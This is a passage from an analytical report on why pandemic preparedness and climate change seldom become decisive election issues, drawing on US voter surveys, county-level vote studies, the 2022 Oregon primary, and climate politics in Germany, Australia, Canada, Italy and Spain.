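Later outbreaks did little to change this, partly because of their timing. SARS spread in 2003, H1N1 influenza in 2009 and Ebola in West Africa in 2014, and none was at its height during a US presidential election. Experts kept warning about pandemics. At a meeting about priorities for the administration that would take office in 2017, Ashish Jha, then director of the Harvard Global Health Institute, said the country was "still not ready for the next big pandemic", according to notes kept by the One Health Commission. In 2018 the White House closed the National Security Council unit that dealt with pandemics. At a press conference in February 2020, as the new coronavirus was spreading, Trump defended cuts to public health agencies by saying "I don't like having thousands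 of people around when you don't need them", according to Government Executive's *Trump Defended Cuts to Public-Health Agencies, on Video* (2020).

Once COVID-19 reached the United States, Trump faced heavy criticism for closing the unit, but until then the 2020 campaign had largely ignored preparedness. In *Pandemic Preparedness Demands More Attention From Presidential Contenders*, published on 1 December 2019, the political scientist Myers looked at the websites of the four leading Democrats, Joe Biden, Elizabeth Warren, Bernie Sanders and Pete Buttigieg. All four had plans for health insurance, but none featured public health prominently. Buttigieg came closest, with a plan to strengthen public health as part of a strategy for racial equality. Two other specialists made the same complaint during the campaign. Kavanagh, in *The Presidential Candidates Are Ignoring the World's Biggest Looming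 Threat*, wrote that every recent president had faced an international outbreak and that each administration had been caught unprepared to some degree. Charles Holmes of Georgetown University appealed to the candidates in KFF's *2020 U.S. Presidential Candidates Should Commit To Improving Pandemic Preparedness, Response*, citing a new study that had found no country ready for a pandemic.

### What voters said in 2020

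A year later the pandemic dominated the news, but the two main voter surveys produced different results on how much it mattered. In AP VoteCast, a survey of more than 100,000 voters, about four in ten called the pandemic the top issue facing the nation and three in ten chose the economy (Webber and Fingerhut, 2020, *Voters say pandemic top issue in election, AP survey finds*). In the exit poll used by several television networks, only 17% said the coronavirus had mattered most in deciding their vote, behind the economy at 35% and racial inequality at 20%.

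Much of the gap probably comes from the wording. One survey asked about the nation's problems and the other about the respondent's own vote, and people can consider a pandemic the country's worst problem while voting on something else. The lists of possible answers also differed, so the difference between the two figures does not show how large the effect of the wording was. The exit poll's question is more useful to campaign strategists, however. In that poll, fewer than one voter in five named the pandemic as the deciding issue, although it had killed more than 230,000 Americans in eight months.

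Even the 17% may be too high, because people may pick their candidate first and then choose an issue to justify the choice, as David Jones, a political scientist who analysed exit polls for CBS, told the CUNY Graduate Center (2020). The split by party fits this. The Journal, citing CNN's figures, reported that about 30% of Biden's voters named the pandemic, compared with 5% of Trump's, while almost six in ten Trump voters and one in ten Biden voters named the economy. Each candidate's voters were more likely to name the subject he was talking about. Both men had reason to stress those subjects, since voters trusted Biden more to handle the virus and, by a narrow margin, Trump to rebuild the economy, according to CKPG Today's *AP VoteCast* (2020).

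### Did the virus cost Trump the election?

Economists have tried to avoid this difficulty by comparing places instead of asking people. The best-known attempt is by Baccini, Brodeur and Weymouth (2020), in *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the 2020 U.S. Presidential Election*. They registered their plan of analysis four days before the election and then compared 2,586 counties:

Change in Trump's vote share, 2016 to 2020 = β × cases per 10,000 people + county characteristics + state effect

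The county characteristics include age, race, education, unemployment and the decline in workplace visits. The state effect means that each county is compared only with others in its state. Simply comparing cases with Trump's 2020 vote would have given the wrong answer, because heavily Republican counties had more cases. Using the change in his vote since 2016 avoids this problem. Baccini and colleagues also ran the same model on the change from 2012 to 2016, before the virus existed, and found no relationship, as expected.

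In the basic estimate, a county with 100 more cases per 10,000 people than similar counties moved 0.13 percentage points further away from Trump, a small effect that is barely statistically significant. But Trump's stronger supporters may also have taken fewer precautions, which would hide some of the damage. Baccini and colleagues therefore predicted each county's cases from the share of its workers in meat-processing plants, which became centres of infection because they are cold, humid and crowded. They then tested whether the predicted cases were related to the change in Trump's vote. This method is valid only if the plants did not affect the change in votes between 2016 and 2020 in any other way. With this method, the estimated loss rises to 1.2 points for the same difference in cases and is highly significant. Rising unemployment had no detectable effect.

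Baccini and colleagues also concluded that Trump would probably have won re-election if cases had been 5% lower. That claim has been widely repeated, but the calculation behind it in the 2020 paper contains an error of scale. For each county, they multiplied the cases avoided per 10,000 people by 0.0012 and treated the result as a fraction of all votes. Their regressions measure votes in percentage points, and a fraction of 0.0012 equals 0.12 percentage points for each case per 10,000 people. That is about ten times the 0.0123 points they estimated using meat plants, and a hundred times their basic estimate.

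In Arizona, the paper's formula gives Trump about 63,000 extra votes from a 5% drop in cases, while the meat-plant estimate gives him about 6,500. He was about 17,000 votes behind in the count the paper used, so he would still have lost even if all 6,500 had switched from Biden, which would have closed the gap by 13,000. The meat-plant estimate also leaves Biden ahead in Georgia, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. If all the extra votes had come from Biden, Trump would have needed about 17% fewer cases to carry Arizona, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, which together would have re-elected him. The revised version, Baccini, Brodeur and Weymouth (2021), kept the 5% figure in its summary and added some evidence that the virus had raised turnout in Biden's favour.

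Lake and Nie (2021), in *The 2020 US Presidential Election*, disputed that COVID-19 cases reduced Trump's vote. They had data for more than 400 additional counties, partly because some results came out later, and they allowed for the effects of Trump's trade war. With the same meat-plant method, they found no significant effect of cases on his vote. When they predicted cases from the share of residents living in nursing homes, more cases went with a better result for Trump. Allowing for the trade war may matter because China put retaliatory tariffs on American pork in 2018, which gave voters in some meat-processing counties another reason to turn against him. Lake and Nie think that fear of losing health insurance hurt Trump far more than the virus did. They estimate that without that fear he would have won Georgia, Arizona and Nevada and come within a few thousand votes in Wisconsin. Mitchell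 (2022), in *Covid-19 and the 2020 presidential election*, found that deaths in a county slightly discouraged people from turning out for Biden, the opposite of what Baccini and colleagues reported for cases.

These studies can detect only differences between places. They would miss a vote Trump lost because someone in a county with few infections blamed him after months of watching overflowing hospitals on television. The pandemic may therefore have hurt Trump everywhere at once, but the local evidence is too contradictory to show that it decided the election.

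### Judging the response and preparing for the next one

Even if the virus cost Trump votes, that would not show that voters wanted the country to prepare for another pandemic. Baccini and colleagues offer two explanations for their result and say that their data cannot distinguish between them. Voters may have punished Trump for his handling of the virus, or the experience may have led some of them to favour a larger safety net, such as public health insurance, which Democrats were more likely to provide. Neither explanation requires voters to care about preparations such as stockpiling masks, monitoring animal diseases or keeping spare vaccine factories ready.

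The prospect of being punished by voters gives a president only a weak reason to prepare for a pandemic. If the meat-plant estimate held everywhere, Trump would have lost about 3 points from the average county's 244 cases per 10,000 people. The United States has had two pandemics on this scale in roughly a century, in 1918 and 2020, or about one every thirteen presidential terms. Preparation that prevented the whole loss would therefore save a president about 0.23 points in an average term. By Healy and Malhotra's estimates, raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 a person gained the president's party 0.77 points, and a president can claim that credit whenever a storm comes.

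### The $30 billion plan

In March 2021, soon after taking office, President Biden signed the American Rescue Plan, a $1.9 trillion relief law that included $10 billion to prepare for future pandemics, about half a per cent of the total. At the end of the month the White House proposed another $30 billion over four years to replenish the national stockpile, speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, and train staff. The proposal would have cost each American about $23 a year.

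Congress never approved the $30 billion. That summer the Senate negotiated a bipartisan infrastructure bill that contained none of the money, as The Fiscal Times' *Is Congress Shortchanging Pandemic Preparedness Funding?* (2021) reported. Supporters hoped to put it in a second, much larger bill that Democrats planned to pass alone, but Senate aides said the amount had shrunk to about $5 billion. Tom Frieden, who had led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention under Obama, told The Hill, "We will not have another moment like this in our lifetimes." Bloomberg Government's *HEALTH CARE BRIEFING* reported that Representative Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, protested to House leaders but got no assurance that they would restore the money.

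In September the White House announced a bigger plan, worth $65.3 billion, but planned to ask Congress for only about $15 billion of it at first, according to The American Prospect. The House's first version of the second bill contained $51.8 billion for public health and pandemic preparedness together. Democrats then cut the whole bill from $3.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion, according to KFF's *Public Health Infrastructure and Pandemic Preparedness Provisions* (2021). The House passed a version in November, but the bill died in the Senate in December when the Democrat Joe Manchin refused to support it. The smaller law that replaced it in 2022 dealt mainly with energy, drug prices and health insurance.

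Common Dreams (2021) best explains why preparedness was cut early. If Democrats had dropped new dental, hearing and vision benefits from the same bill, AARP, the large lobby for older Americans, would have protested. Public health officials lobbied Congress for preparedness, but few voters expected to receive anything from it.

Congress did act on a cheaper measure in 2022, when members of both parties passed a law requiring a White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy. The office opened in the summer of 2023 and had 15 staff at its peak. It cost so little that nobody had to give up another priority to fund it. The law also let each president decide whether to use the office.

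### Carrick Flynn in Oregon

One candidate, Carrick Flynn, did make pandemic prevention a main cause. In May 2022 he was one of nine Democrats competing for the nomination in Oregon's new 6th congressional district, which the state gained after the 2020 census. Flynn had never held office. According to OPB (2022), the state's public broadcaster, he came from the small Oregon town of Vernonia, where he said he had grown up poor. He later went to Yale Law School and advised the federal government on technology and disaster preparedness, OPB reported. His campaign manager said he was running so that the country would never again go through a pandemic like COVID-19.

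Most of the money behind Flynn came from Sam Bankman-Fried, then the billionaire head of a cryptocurrency exchange. He was the main funder of Protect Our Future, a super PAC, which is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. It spent more than $11 million on Flynn, according to Willamette Week's *Crypto-Backed Oregon Congressional Candidate Lost to Andrea Salinas Despite $13 Million* (2022). House Majority PAC, which has ties to House leaders and works to elect Democrats to the chamber, added about $1 million.

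Flynn lost to Andrea Salinas, a state representative, who received 36.8% of the vote (26,101 votes) to his 18.4% (13,052), according to Ballotpedia's *Carrick Flynn*. Protect Our Future had spent more than $840 for each vote he received.

Rivals and reporters mostly blamed the money for Flynn's loss. Six other Democratic candidates attacked the outside spending at a joint event in April, which East Oregonian covered in *Democratic rivals say Oregon's new congressional district is not for sale*. The campaign manager of one of them told Willamette Week, for *A Crypto Billionaire's Campaign Spending Achieved Little in Oregon* (2022), that so much spending had turned the election into a referendum on Flynn. Most voters knew him only from television.

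Salinas was also a stronger candidate in ordinary ways. She had a legislative record and the backing of a large union, SEIU Local 503, and the Oregon League of Conservation Voters, two groups that could bring voters to the polls. Then, two weeks before the primary, someone leaked the Supreme Court's draft decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, just as Salinas was running an advertisement about abortion rights. Protect Our Future, the committee that cared most about pandemics, responded by closing its campaign with an advertisement about the mistreatment of Flynn's late mother in a care home.

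The race was a poor test of whether voters care about pandemic prevention. A fair test would need a candidate with Salinas's record who campaigned on Flynn's cause, or a candidate who campaigned on that cause without the money behind Flynn. Candidates talked to OPB mainly about health care and climate change. Nobody in the Democratic primary opposed preparing for pandemics, so a voter who cared about the issue could reasonably assume that Salinas would support the same bills as Flynn.

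The result shows that money alone could not make preparedness a reason to vote for someone. Several such campaigns might have, but Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed six months later and a jury convicted him of fraud in 2023.

### The 2024 campaign

By 2024 COVID-19 had almost vanished from politics. In a Pew survey cited by the Los Angeles Times' *Mistrust, fights and blood sport* (2024), the public's top priorities were the economy, health care costs, education and terrorism. Both parties' conventions that summer led to outbreaks among attendees. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Both Parties Greet Covid Spike with Collective Shrug* (2024), called the most animating issue of 2020 an "afterthought" for both nominees. Celinda Lake, a pollster for Biden's 2020 campaign, told Politico that voters did not like anyone bringing it up.

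The pandemic still affected the election through other issues. The Los Angeles Times traced part of the dispute over immigration to the end of pandemic-era limits on border crossings, and found a lasting mistrust of institutions. In NOTUS's *The Big Issue Still Weighing On Voters That Hardly Anyone Wants to Discuss*, Barack Obama attributed the close race to the damage the pandemic had done to families and businesses. Voters were therefore still reacting to the last pandemic, mostly without connecting it to the risk of another.

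For once, the candidates held clearly different positions on preparedness. In interviews that TIME (2024) published in April, Trump said he would probably disband the new pandemic office. He described it as "a way of giving out pork" and, according to PBS's *Trump promises to change pandemic defenses created by Biden health officials*, as "a very expensive solution to something that won't work". He argued that pandemics are hard to predict and that a government can mobilise when one arrives. Biden's campaign attacked him the same day. It had a current example of the office's work to use, since bird flu was spreading through American dairy herds and the office was helping to keep milk safe. The dispute never became a campaign theme, and reporters barely pressed either nominee on it in the autumn.

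### Preparedness in 2025 and 2026

Trump largely did what he had said he would. Gerald Parker, who had been appointed to lead the pandemic office, resigned, and from mid-2025 the office had no staff, although Think Global Health pointed out that the law still required it to exist. When bird flu drove up egg prices, which shoppers could check every week, the government made lowering them a leading goal of its response, ahead of planning for a strain that might spread between people, KVIA reported.

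Over the following year the country had a record measles outbreak, and hantavirus broke out on a cruise ship. An Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of Congo was on course to become the largest ever recorded. In July 2026 the White House put Sara Brenner in charge of the office and appointed a second specialist, Rachel Idowu, to the National Security Council. Former officials told NOTUS for *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* that both were capable but that two people could not do the work. In 2025 Trump had ordered new rules for experiments that could make germs more dangerous, with deadlines of up to 180 days. A year later the rules were still unfinished. The administration had returned to the subject when outbreaks forced it to, with a fraction of the earlier staff.

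### Why no constituency formed

The idea that political attention needs an event and a ready solution is a poor explanation of what happened in the spring of 2021. The pandemic was still under way, officials had a costed list of measures they knew how to carry out, and a president who wanted them had a majority in both houses, so large spending on those measures should have followed. Defenders of the idea could answer that the opportunity had already passed, because vaccines were arriving and people had begun to think about normal life. That is possible, but it would mean that the opportunity ended within about a year of the first lockdowns, while thousands of Americans were still dying every week.

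There is little sign that powerful interests kept pandemic preparedness off the political agenda. Few groups openly opposed it, but it lacked organised supporters. Crenson gave the same reason for the lack of organised support for clean air, which is that everyone benefits a little and no group can expect a payment.

Party avoidance explains more, especially the Democrats' silence in 2024. Voters had trusted them more than Republicans on the virus in 2020, but the subject now reminded voters of closed schools and vaccine mandates. The Heritage Foundation (2025), a conservative think tank, wrote that officials had "pushed unwarranted school and business closures" and "forced illegal mandates", and called for reform of the health agencies. On this view, the country's main mistake was doing too much. People who hold it may still favour bigger stockpiles, but a politician who proposes to prepare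 for the next pandemic now has to explain that she does not mean closing schools. Party avoidance cannot account for 2021, though, when Democrats proposed the funding and then cut it themselves.

The explanation that fits best is that voters give prevention little weight when they vote, not that they oppose it. Members of Congress behaved as if cutting preparedness would lose them no votes, and no evidence suggests they were wrong. Yet the surveys by Gilens and colleagues suggest that every district had people who put prevention first. These people had no organisation to tell them how their representative had voted, and most had a more pressing reason to choose a candidate.

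The pandemic's scale did not help the case for preparedness because, unlike Birkland's focusing events, it left no clear group of victims. After an oil spill, the fishermen on the affected coast are easy to identify and know what they want. About two in ten voters in 2020 had lost a close friend or relative to the virus, but they were spread across the country and disagreed about who was to blame. Relief had a clearer constituency, since the laws of 2020 and 2021 sent money to households, hospitals and businesses that noticed when it stopped.

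Downs expected agencies created during a burst of public attention to outlast it, but the pandemic office that opened in 2023 had no staff two years later.

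## Climate change in election campaigns

Climate change has had organised supporters for decades, whereas pandemic preparedness had hardly any. Environmental groups campaign on it, one of the two main American parties has made it a signature cause, and since 1989 Gallup has asked Americans how much they worry about it. Yet climate change has not become decisive in elections, so a party and a movement are not enough to make a slow-moving technology risk decisive.

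### Worried voters with other priorities

In Gallup's March 2026 survey, 44% of Americans worried "a great deal" about the climate, as Jones (2026) reported in *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* Another 22% worried "a fair amount", according to Global Government Forum's *Climate change concern among US citizens at near-record high* (2026). The share worried a great deal has ranged from 25% in 2011 to a record 46% in 2020.

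The figures are much lower when polls ask about voting. Before the 2022 midterm elections, 26% of registered voters in Gallup's *Economy Is Top Election Issue; Abortion and Crime Next* (2022) called climate change extremely important to their vote. That put it last of seven issues, behind relations with Russia. It came 21st of 22 in Gallup's *2024 Presidential Election Fall Benchmark* (2024), ahead only of transgender rights. In Rasmussen Reports' *Midterms 2026* (2026), 48% of likely voters named the economy as the issue that would matter most to them, and 2% named climate change.

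People can give all these answers without contradicting themselves. A respondent can worry a great deal about the climate, drinking water and vanishing species at once. She can also rate several issues as important. Half of the registered voters in Gallup's 2024 survey rated climate change extremely or very important, but 90% said the same of the economy. When a question allows only one answer, people tend to name problems that are already bad, as Wlezien's account would predict. A voter who is paying more for petrol this month may name the economy even if she thinks the climate matters more in the long run.

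Voters' pledges are also a poor guide to how they vote. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (Leiserowitz, Kotcher et al., 2026) found in April 2026 that 58% of registered voters would prefer a candidate who supported action on global warming and only 14% one who opposed it. In the same survey, 31% said they would vote only for a congressional candidate who favoured more renewable energy. It is hard to believe that so many would reject a candidate over renewable energy when 2% call climate change their top issue. The 59% who answered the same question by saying that a candidate's position on it would not decide their vote are more believable.

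Concern about climate change also differs by party, which the national averages don't show. UPI (2026) reported that only 6% of Republicans worry a great deal about it. In Gallup's 2022 survey, Democrats ranked climate change second only to abortion and were 40 points more likely than Republicans to call it extremely important, the largest party gap on any issue. Most people who give climate change heavy weight already vote for the party that agrees with them, so a campaign that makes them care more may raise turnout but wins over few new supporters.

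### What debate moderators asked

Televised debates are a useful measure of campaign attention because moderators choose a few subjects to raise before the campaign's largest audience. The table covers general-election debates between presidential and vice-presidential candidates. For the years up to 2020, it uses Climate Power 2020's *Climate Change In Past Debates* (2020), which lists the questions on climate and the environment since 2000. Climate Power is a campaign group that wanted more such questions, but it prints their wording, so readers can check the count. The later debates and one question missing from the list come from news reports.

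| Year | Debates | Debates with a climate question | Questions, including follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 2012 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2016 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2020 | 3 | 3 | 22 or 23 |
| 2024 | 3 | 3 | at least 3 |

In the final presidential debate of 2008, the moderator, Bob Schieffer, asked about "energy and climate control", and John McCain corrected him, according to the transcript in NRDC's *No Debate*. The only related question in the 2016 debates came from Kenneth Bone, an audience member who worked at an Illinois coal plant. He asked how to meet the country's energy needs while protecting the environment and the jobs of people like him. Grist (2020) noted that without his question, the candidates might have spent no time on climate change, instead of five and a half minutes.

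The 2020 total looks large partly because it includes follow-up questions. Climate Power counts seven questions in the first debate, but its list includes one of them twice. In *Climate change, fittingly, closed the final presidential debate of 2020*, Cooper (2020) counted 13 questions on climate or the environment among the 102 in the last debate. According to Gustin (2020), in *Climate Change Gets Its Own Segment at Trump-Biden Debate*, that was also the first presidential debate to have climate change as a topic set in advance. The first debate that year spent ten and a half minutes on climate change. By the cruder measure of whether the subject came up at all, 2024 matched 2020, and 2008 was close behind.

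The time and follow-up given to climate change in presidential debates fell in 2024. In June, moderators asked Donald Trump whether he would try to slow the climate crisis, and he talked about policing and immigration instead, according to Eos' *One Question About Climate and Barely an Answer at Biden-Trump Debate* (2024). In September, Legal Planet's *The Harris-Trump Debate and Environmental Policy* (2024) counted one question about fighting climate change and one about fracking, an oil and gas extraction method that matters to jobs in Pennsylvania. Kamala Harris promised not to ban fracking. She answered the climate question by talking about home insurance, factory jobs and record gas production, and Trump talked about Mexican car plants and payments from China. Media Matters (2024), a liberal monitoring group, found no segment that mentioned the climate exchange in the more than 31 hours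 of debate coverage that the three main cable news channels broadcast over the next 24 hours.

Debate moderators choose questions partly by looking at polls of undecided and occasional voters, the communications scholar David Steinberg told Grist. If so, these voters' low ranking of climate change helps keep it out of the debates that might have raised that ranking. But in 2020 moderators asked about it at length during the pandemic, while wildfires were burning in the West and the candidates plainly disagreed. In 2012 neither candidate wanted to discuss it, and no moderator raised it.

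### How climate became a Democratic issue

In 2008 McCain and Barack Obama both proposed a national cap on emissions, so a moderator could not have set them against each other on whether to limit emissions. Sarah Palin, McCain's running mate, said in a debate that climate change was real and that the country had to reduce emissions.

*US Partisan Polarization on Climate Change* (Egan and Mullin, 2023) describes the failure of a 2009 cap-and-trade bill, which would have limited total emissions and let companies buy and sell permits. More than one in six House Democrats voted against it, mostly because of unions or carbon-heavy industries in their districts, and it passed the House only with some Republican votes. The Senate never passed it. Democrats then controlled the presidency and both houses, so their divisions hurt the bill as much as Republican opposition did.

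Over the next decade, Democrats lost seats in coal and oil country and won districts with many professionals whose jobs did not depend on fossil fuels. Unions and environmental groups fought less. By 2022 the Democrats could pass the Inflation Reduction Act without any Republican votes, but they needed all 50 of their senators, including Joe Manchin of coal-producing West Virginia. Manchin had blocked the larger bill that was meant to include money for pandemics. The 2022 act relied mainly on subsidies for clean energy, so it burdened coal and oil workers much less than a cap on emissions would have.

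Democrats now have a reputation for handling climate change better than Republicans, the kind of reputation Petrocik called issue ownership. In a poll cited in *US voters' climate change opinions swing elections, analysis finds* (2024), they led Republicans by 26 points on climate, their largest lead on any issue. In July 2026 they led by 14 points on environmental policy (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, 2026). On the economy, the issue voters most wanted candidates to discuss, 37% agreed with the Democrats and 36% with the Republicans. A Democratic campaign with limited time would probably gain more from trying to win voters on the economy than from reminding them of its lead on climate.

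Issue ownership has also made climate change harder to raise with the other party's voters. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, compared climate scepticism across nearly 200 polls with what politicians were saying in the news. Messages from Democratic leaders were associated with rising scepticism, including among Republicans, and a survey experiment on 3,000 Americans gave similar results. The participants were recruited from a website for paid online tasks and were not a cross-section of the country. Still, if a Democrat's speech on climate persuades some Republicans that Democrats invented the danger, Democratic campaigning makes the issue matter more to Democrats while hardening Republican opposition.

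Egan and Mullin show that belief in climate change and concern about it rose among Democrats over two decades and fell among Republicans, so the national average barely changed. In Gallup's surveys, 16% of registered voters called climate change extremely important to their vote in January 2016, 28% in September 2020 and 21% in September 2024. Gallup asked only half of its sample this question in 2020 and 2024, so the drop between those years could be due to chance.

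### Did climate opinion decide the 2020 election?

An issue that few voters put first can still affect an election if the parties are far apart on it and the result is close. Burgess and colleagues (2024), in *Climate change opinion and recent presidential elections*, tried to measure how much climate change had this effect. They used surveys of 7,607 voters in 2016 and 4,513 in 2020, which recorded votes, backgrounds and views on 22 issues. One question asked voters to rate the importance of climate change on a four-point scale.

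Their first method was logistic regression. In outline, if p is the probability that a person votes Democratic:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × climate opinion + the other 21 issue opinions + demographics

The number b measures how much the odds differ between two people who are one step apart on the climate scale but match on everything else in the model. The same shift in the odds changes an undecided voter's probability more than a loyal voter's. If one step up the climate scale added 0.4 to the left-hand side (an invented figure), someone with a 50% chance of voting Democratic would rise to 60%, while someone at 95% would rise to only about 97%. This is one reason the estimated effect was strongest among independents. The second method, a probability forest, averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts voters by their answers. It does not assume that each opinion adds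 to the others in a fixed way.

Burgess and colleagues then used both models to predict the 2020 result without the effect of climate opinion, or with concern held at its 2016 level. In either case, the national margin moved towards the Republicans by three points or more, according to Anthropocene's *Climate concerns are driving small but pivotal shifts in voting choices* (2024). A three-point change requires only 1.5% of voters to switch sides. A simulation of the Electoral College suggested that Trump would probably have won.

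The greatest difficulty in measuring how climate opinion affects votes is that climate opinion and party loyalty have become nearly the same thing. *Putting climate on the ballot* (Burgess 2024) reports that 67% of voters surveyed in 2020 rated climate change somewhat or very important, and that 77% of those supported Biden. Those supporters made up 52% of everyone surveyed, slightly more than Biden's entire national vote share, so even if the sample leaned his way, hardly any of the remaining third can have voted for him. An opinion this closely tied to party will predict votes very well in a statistical model, whether it caused them or people picked it up from their party. Adjusting for 21 other opinions helps only partly, because people pick those up from their party too.

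The study also can't show why climate opinion might move votes. One of Burgess's guesses is that some moderates see denial of well-established science as a sign of poor judgement in general. If that is right, a Republican who accepted the science but did nothing about climate change might recover most of the lost votes. In a later Guided Civic Revival article, *Climate change did not cost Democrats the 2024 election*, Burgess called the size of the effect "impossible to estimate precisely", but said it clearly helped the Democrats in both 2016 and 2020.

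Climate change could have decided the election even if its effect was much smaller than three points. Biden won Georgia by 0.2% of the vote, Arizona by 0.3% and Wisconsin by 0.6%, and without those states he would not have had a majority in the Electoral College. Even if two-thirds of the estimate is spurious, the rest might still have tipped the result. But the same is true of anything else worth a point to Biden, and economists have made a similar claim for COVID-19. In an election this close, an issue can be decisive even if voters gave it little weight.

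### Germany and Australia

Climate change rarely came up in campaigns across much of Europe and Latin America in 2024, even in countries that recognised it as a major problem, Planet Detroit (2025) reported. It came up more in Germany's 2021 campaign and Australia's 2019 and 2022 campaigns. In the weeks before Germany voted in September 2021, more than four in ten people named climate or the environment among the country's most important problems in the Politbarometer, a regular poll that uses an open question. That share is notable because open questions of this type usually understate concern about future harm.

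In Germany's 2021 federal election, the Greens won 14.8%, their best result in a national election, up from 8.9% in 2017. They had polled above 20% that spring. On election day, about a fifth of voters said that climate and the environment had mattered most to their choice, fewer than named pensions and other social security. The Social Democrats came first after campaigning on a higher minimum wage, stable pensions and the steadiness of their candidate, Olaf Scholz. Voters' concern about climate helped the party most associated with the issue, but not enough to make it one of the two largest.

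In July 2021, ten weeks before Germany's federal election, floods in the west of the country killed more than 180 people. The timing seemed ideal for drawing voters' attention to climate change, and scientists quickly connected the floods with a warming climate. *If not now, when?* (Garside and Zhai 2022) and *Natural Disasters and Green Party Support* (Hilbig and Riaz 2024) compared how the Green vote changed in flooded places and in places that stayed dry. The floods gave the party at most a small gain. Such comparisons would miss an effect that reached the whole country through television, but national polls showed no jump either, and the Greens polled lower in September than in early July. The floods' most visible political effect was on Armin Laschet, the Christian Democrats' candidate, who was filmed laughing during a visit to a devastated town.

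An earlier German flood had moved many more votes. In August 2002 the Elbe burst its banks weeks before an election, and the Social Democratic government quickly sent aid to the victims. Bechtel and Hainmueller (2011), in *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?*, estimated that the aid raised the party's vote in the affected areas by about 7 points and that a quarter of the gain lasted until the next election, three years later. As in American counties, voters rewarded relief. A flood gave them much less reason to vote for a party whose remedy for climate change would take decades and also depend on other countries.

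Climate change contributed to the Australian Labor Party's defeat in the 2019 election, which it had expected to win. Labor, then in opposition, proposed to cut emissions by 45% from their 2005 level by 2030, while the conservative government proposed 26 to 28%. About three in ten users of Vote Compass, an online questionnaire run by the public broadcaster, named the environment as their top issue, up from about one in ten in 2016. Users chose to take part, so the increase is more reliable than the share itself. Labor led in the polls, but its leader struggled to say what the target would cost the economy, and the party was ambiguous about a huge new coal mine in Queensland. The swing against Labor exceeded 10 points in two Queensland seats that depend on coal. In a wealthy part of Sydney, by contrast, an independent who campaigned on the climate defeated Tony Abbott, a former prime minister.

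Three years later, after catastrophic bushfires and floods, Labor won with a 43% emissions-reduction target, which it presented as a plan for jobs and cheaper power. Six more independents, known as teals for their campaign colours, took prosperous city seats from the conservative Liberal Party. They campaigned on climate, corruption and the treatment of women, so nobody can say how many people voted for them because of climate. Australians must vote, and they rank the candidates, so a Liberal supporter could put an independent first without helping Labor. An American in the same position would usually have had to vote for a Democrat.

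### The votes a remedy can cost

An issue's prominence can have opposite effects in different places, as it did in Queensland and Sydney. Three studies measure more precisely what happens to governments that act on climate change and who gets the votes.

Stokes (2015) studied wind power in Ontario in *Governments who push popular climate policies can be punished*, and published the full analysis in a journal the following year. In 2009 the provincial Liberal government passed a law that encouraged wind farms and took away local communities' right to refuse them. Developers built where the wind was strong, which created something close to an experiment. Stokes compared how the Liberal vote changed between elections in otherwise similar places with and without turbines. She also used wind speed to predict where turbines would go.

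Ontario's Liberals lost between 4 and 10% of the vote in places where turbines were built or planned, and the effect extended about three kilometres. Voters blamed the provincial party that had passed the law, and the federal Liberals did not lose votes in the same places. The estimates assume that windy rural areas would otherwise have voted like less windy ones. In 2011 the provincial Liberals finished one seat short of a majority. Most Ontarians favoured wind power, but few had a reason to reward the government for turbines built in other townships, while people who lived near turbines had a strong reason to vote against the government. A Conservative government repealed the law in 2018.

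Wind farms do not always have this effect. American districts that gained turbines have tended to shift towards the Democrats, perhaps because landowners collect rent and counties collect taxes. Voters have less reason to punish politicians for a project when it pays local people and they can refuse it.

Costs that fall on households can also move votes. Colantone, Di Lonardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Political Consequences of Green Policies*, studied a ban on older, more polluting cars that Milan introduced in 2019. The ban cost the median affected owner €3,750. Lega, a right-wing populist party, opposed it. The ban depended on fuel as well as emission class, so it covered some diesel cars but not petrol cars of the same class. Colantone and colleagues surveyed drivers and found that owners of banned cars were on average 13.5 percentage points more likely to vote for Lega in that year's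 European election than owners of comparable cars that were not banned. Owners of banned cars had not become more hostile to environmental protection in general, and those the local government had compensated were no more likely to switch to Lega than unaffected drivers were.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. *What the Eighteen-Point Green Backlash Measures* (2026), a replication that appears to be the work of an AI system, reproduced every published coefficient but questioned an often-quoted figure of 18.3 points. That figure comes from a double comparison, which subtracts the gap between diesel and petrol owners of newer cars from the same gap in the banned generation. A simple comparison of affected and unaffected owners gives 2 points, which could be chance, or 8 points after adjusting for their backgrounds. The double comparison is better if the fuel gap would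 have been the same in both generations without the ban. Otherwise, its estimate is too large. A sensible reading is that the ban moved some votes, but nobody knows whether it moved one affected driver in twelve or one in six.

### Compensation

*How to Get Coal Country to Vote for Climate Policy* (Bolet, Green and González-Eguino, 2024) describes a case in which a government closed an industry and gained votes. In October 2018 Spain's new Socialist government agreed with the mining unions to shut most of the remaining coal mines by the end of the year. In return it promised about €250 million of investment over the following decade, early retirement for miners over 48, retraining, and work restoring the land around the pits. Between the 2016 and 2019 elections, the change in the Socialist vote was roughly two points more favourable to the party in coal-mining municipalities than in similar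 places without mines. The closures therefore do not seem to have angered voters as the turbines did in Ontario.

The unions' part in the deal probably mattered, because people in mining towns heard from organisations they trusted that the terms were fair, and the unions could tell their members who had secured the money. This fits Healy and Malhotra's finding about disaster relief, since the payments went to people who knew they were receiving them.

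Spain was also an easy case. Only about a thousand miners were left, so the government could offer generous terms at little cost. European rules on subsidies already required unprofitable mines to close by the end of 2018, so voters could blame the EU for the closures and still credit the Spanish government for the money. A government that wanted to close a profitable oil industry with hundreds of thousands of workers would have neither advantage.

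Spreading compensation across a whole population works less well. In 2019 Canada began charging for carbon in fuel and returning most of the money to households, the majority of which received more than they paid directly. Mildenberger, Lachapelle and colleagues (2022), in *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support for carbon pricing*, found that few Canadians knew this and that many underestimated their rebates. Telling people their true amount did not increase their support and may have deepened opposition. Drivers saw the charge whenever they bought fuel, but the rebate arrived as a quarterly bank deposit that many did not connect with the charge.

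### The backlash of 2025 and 2026

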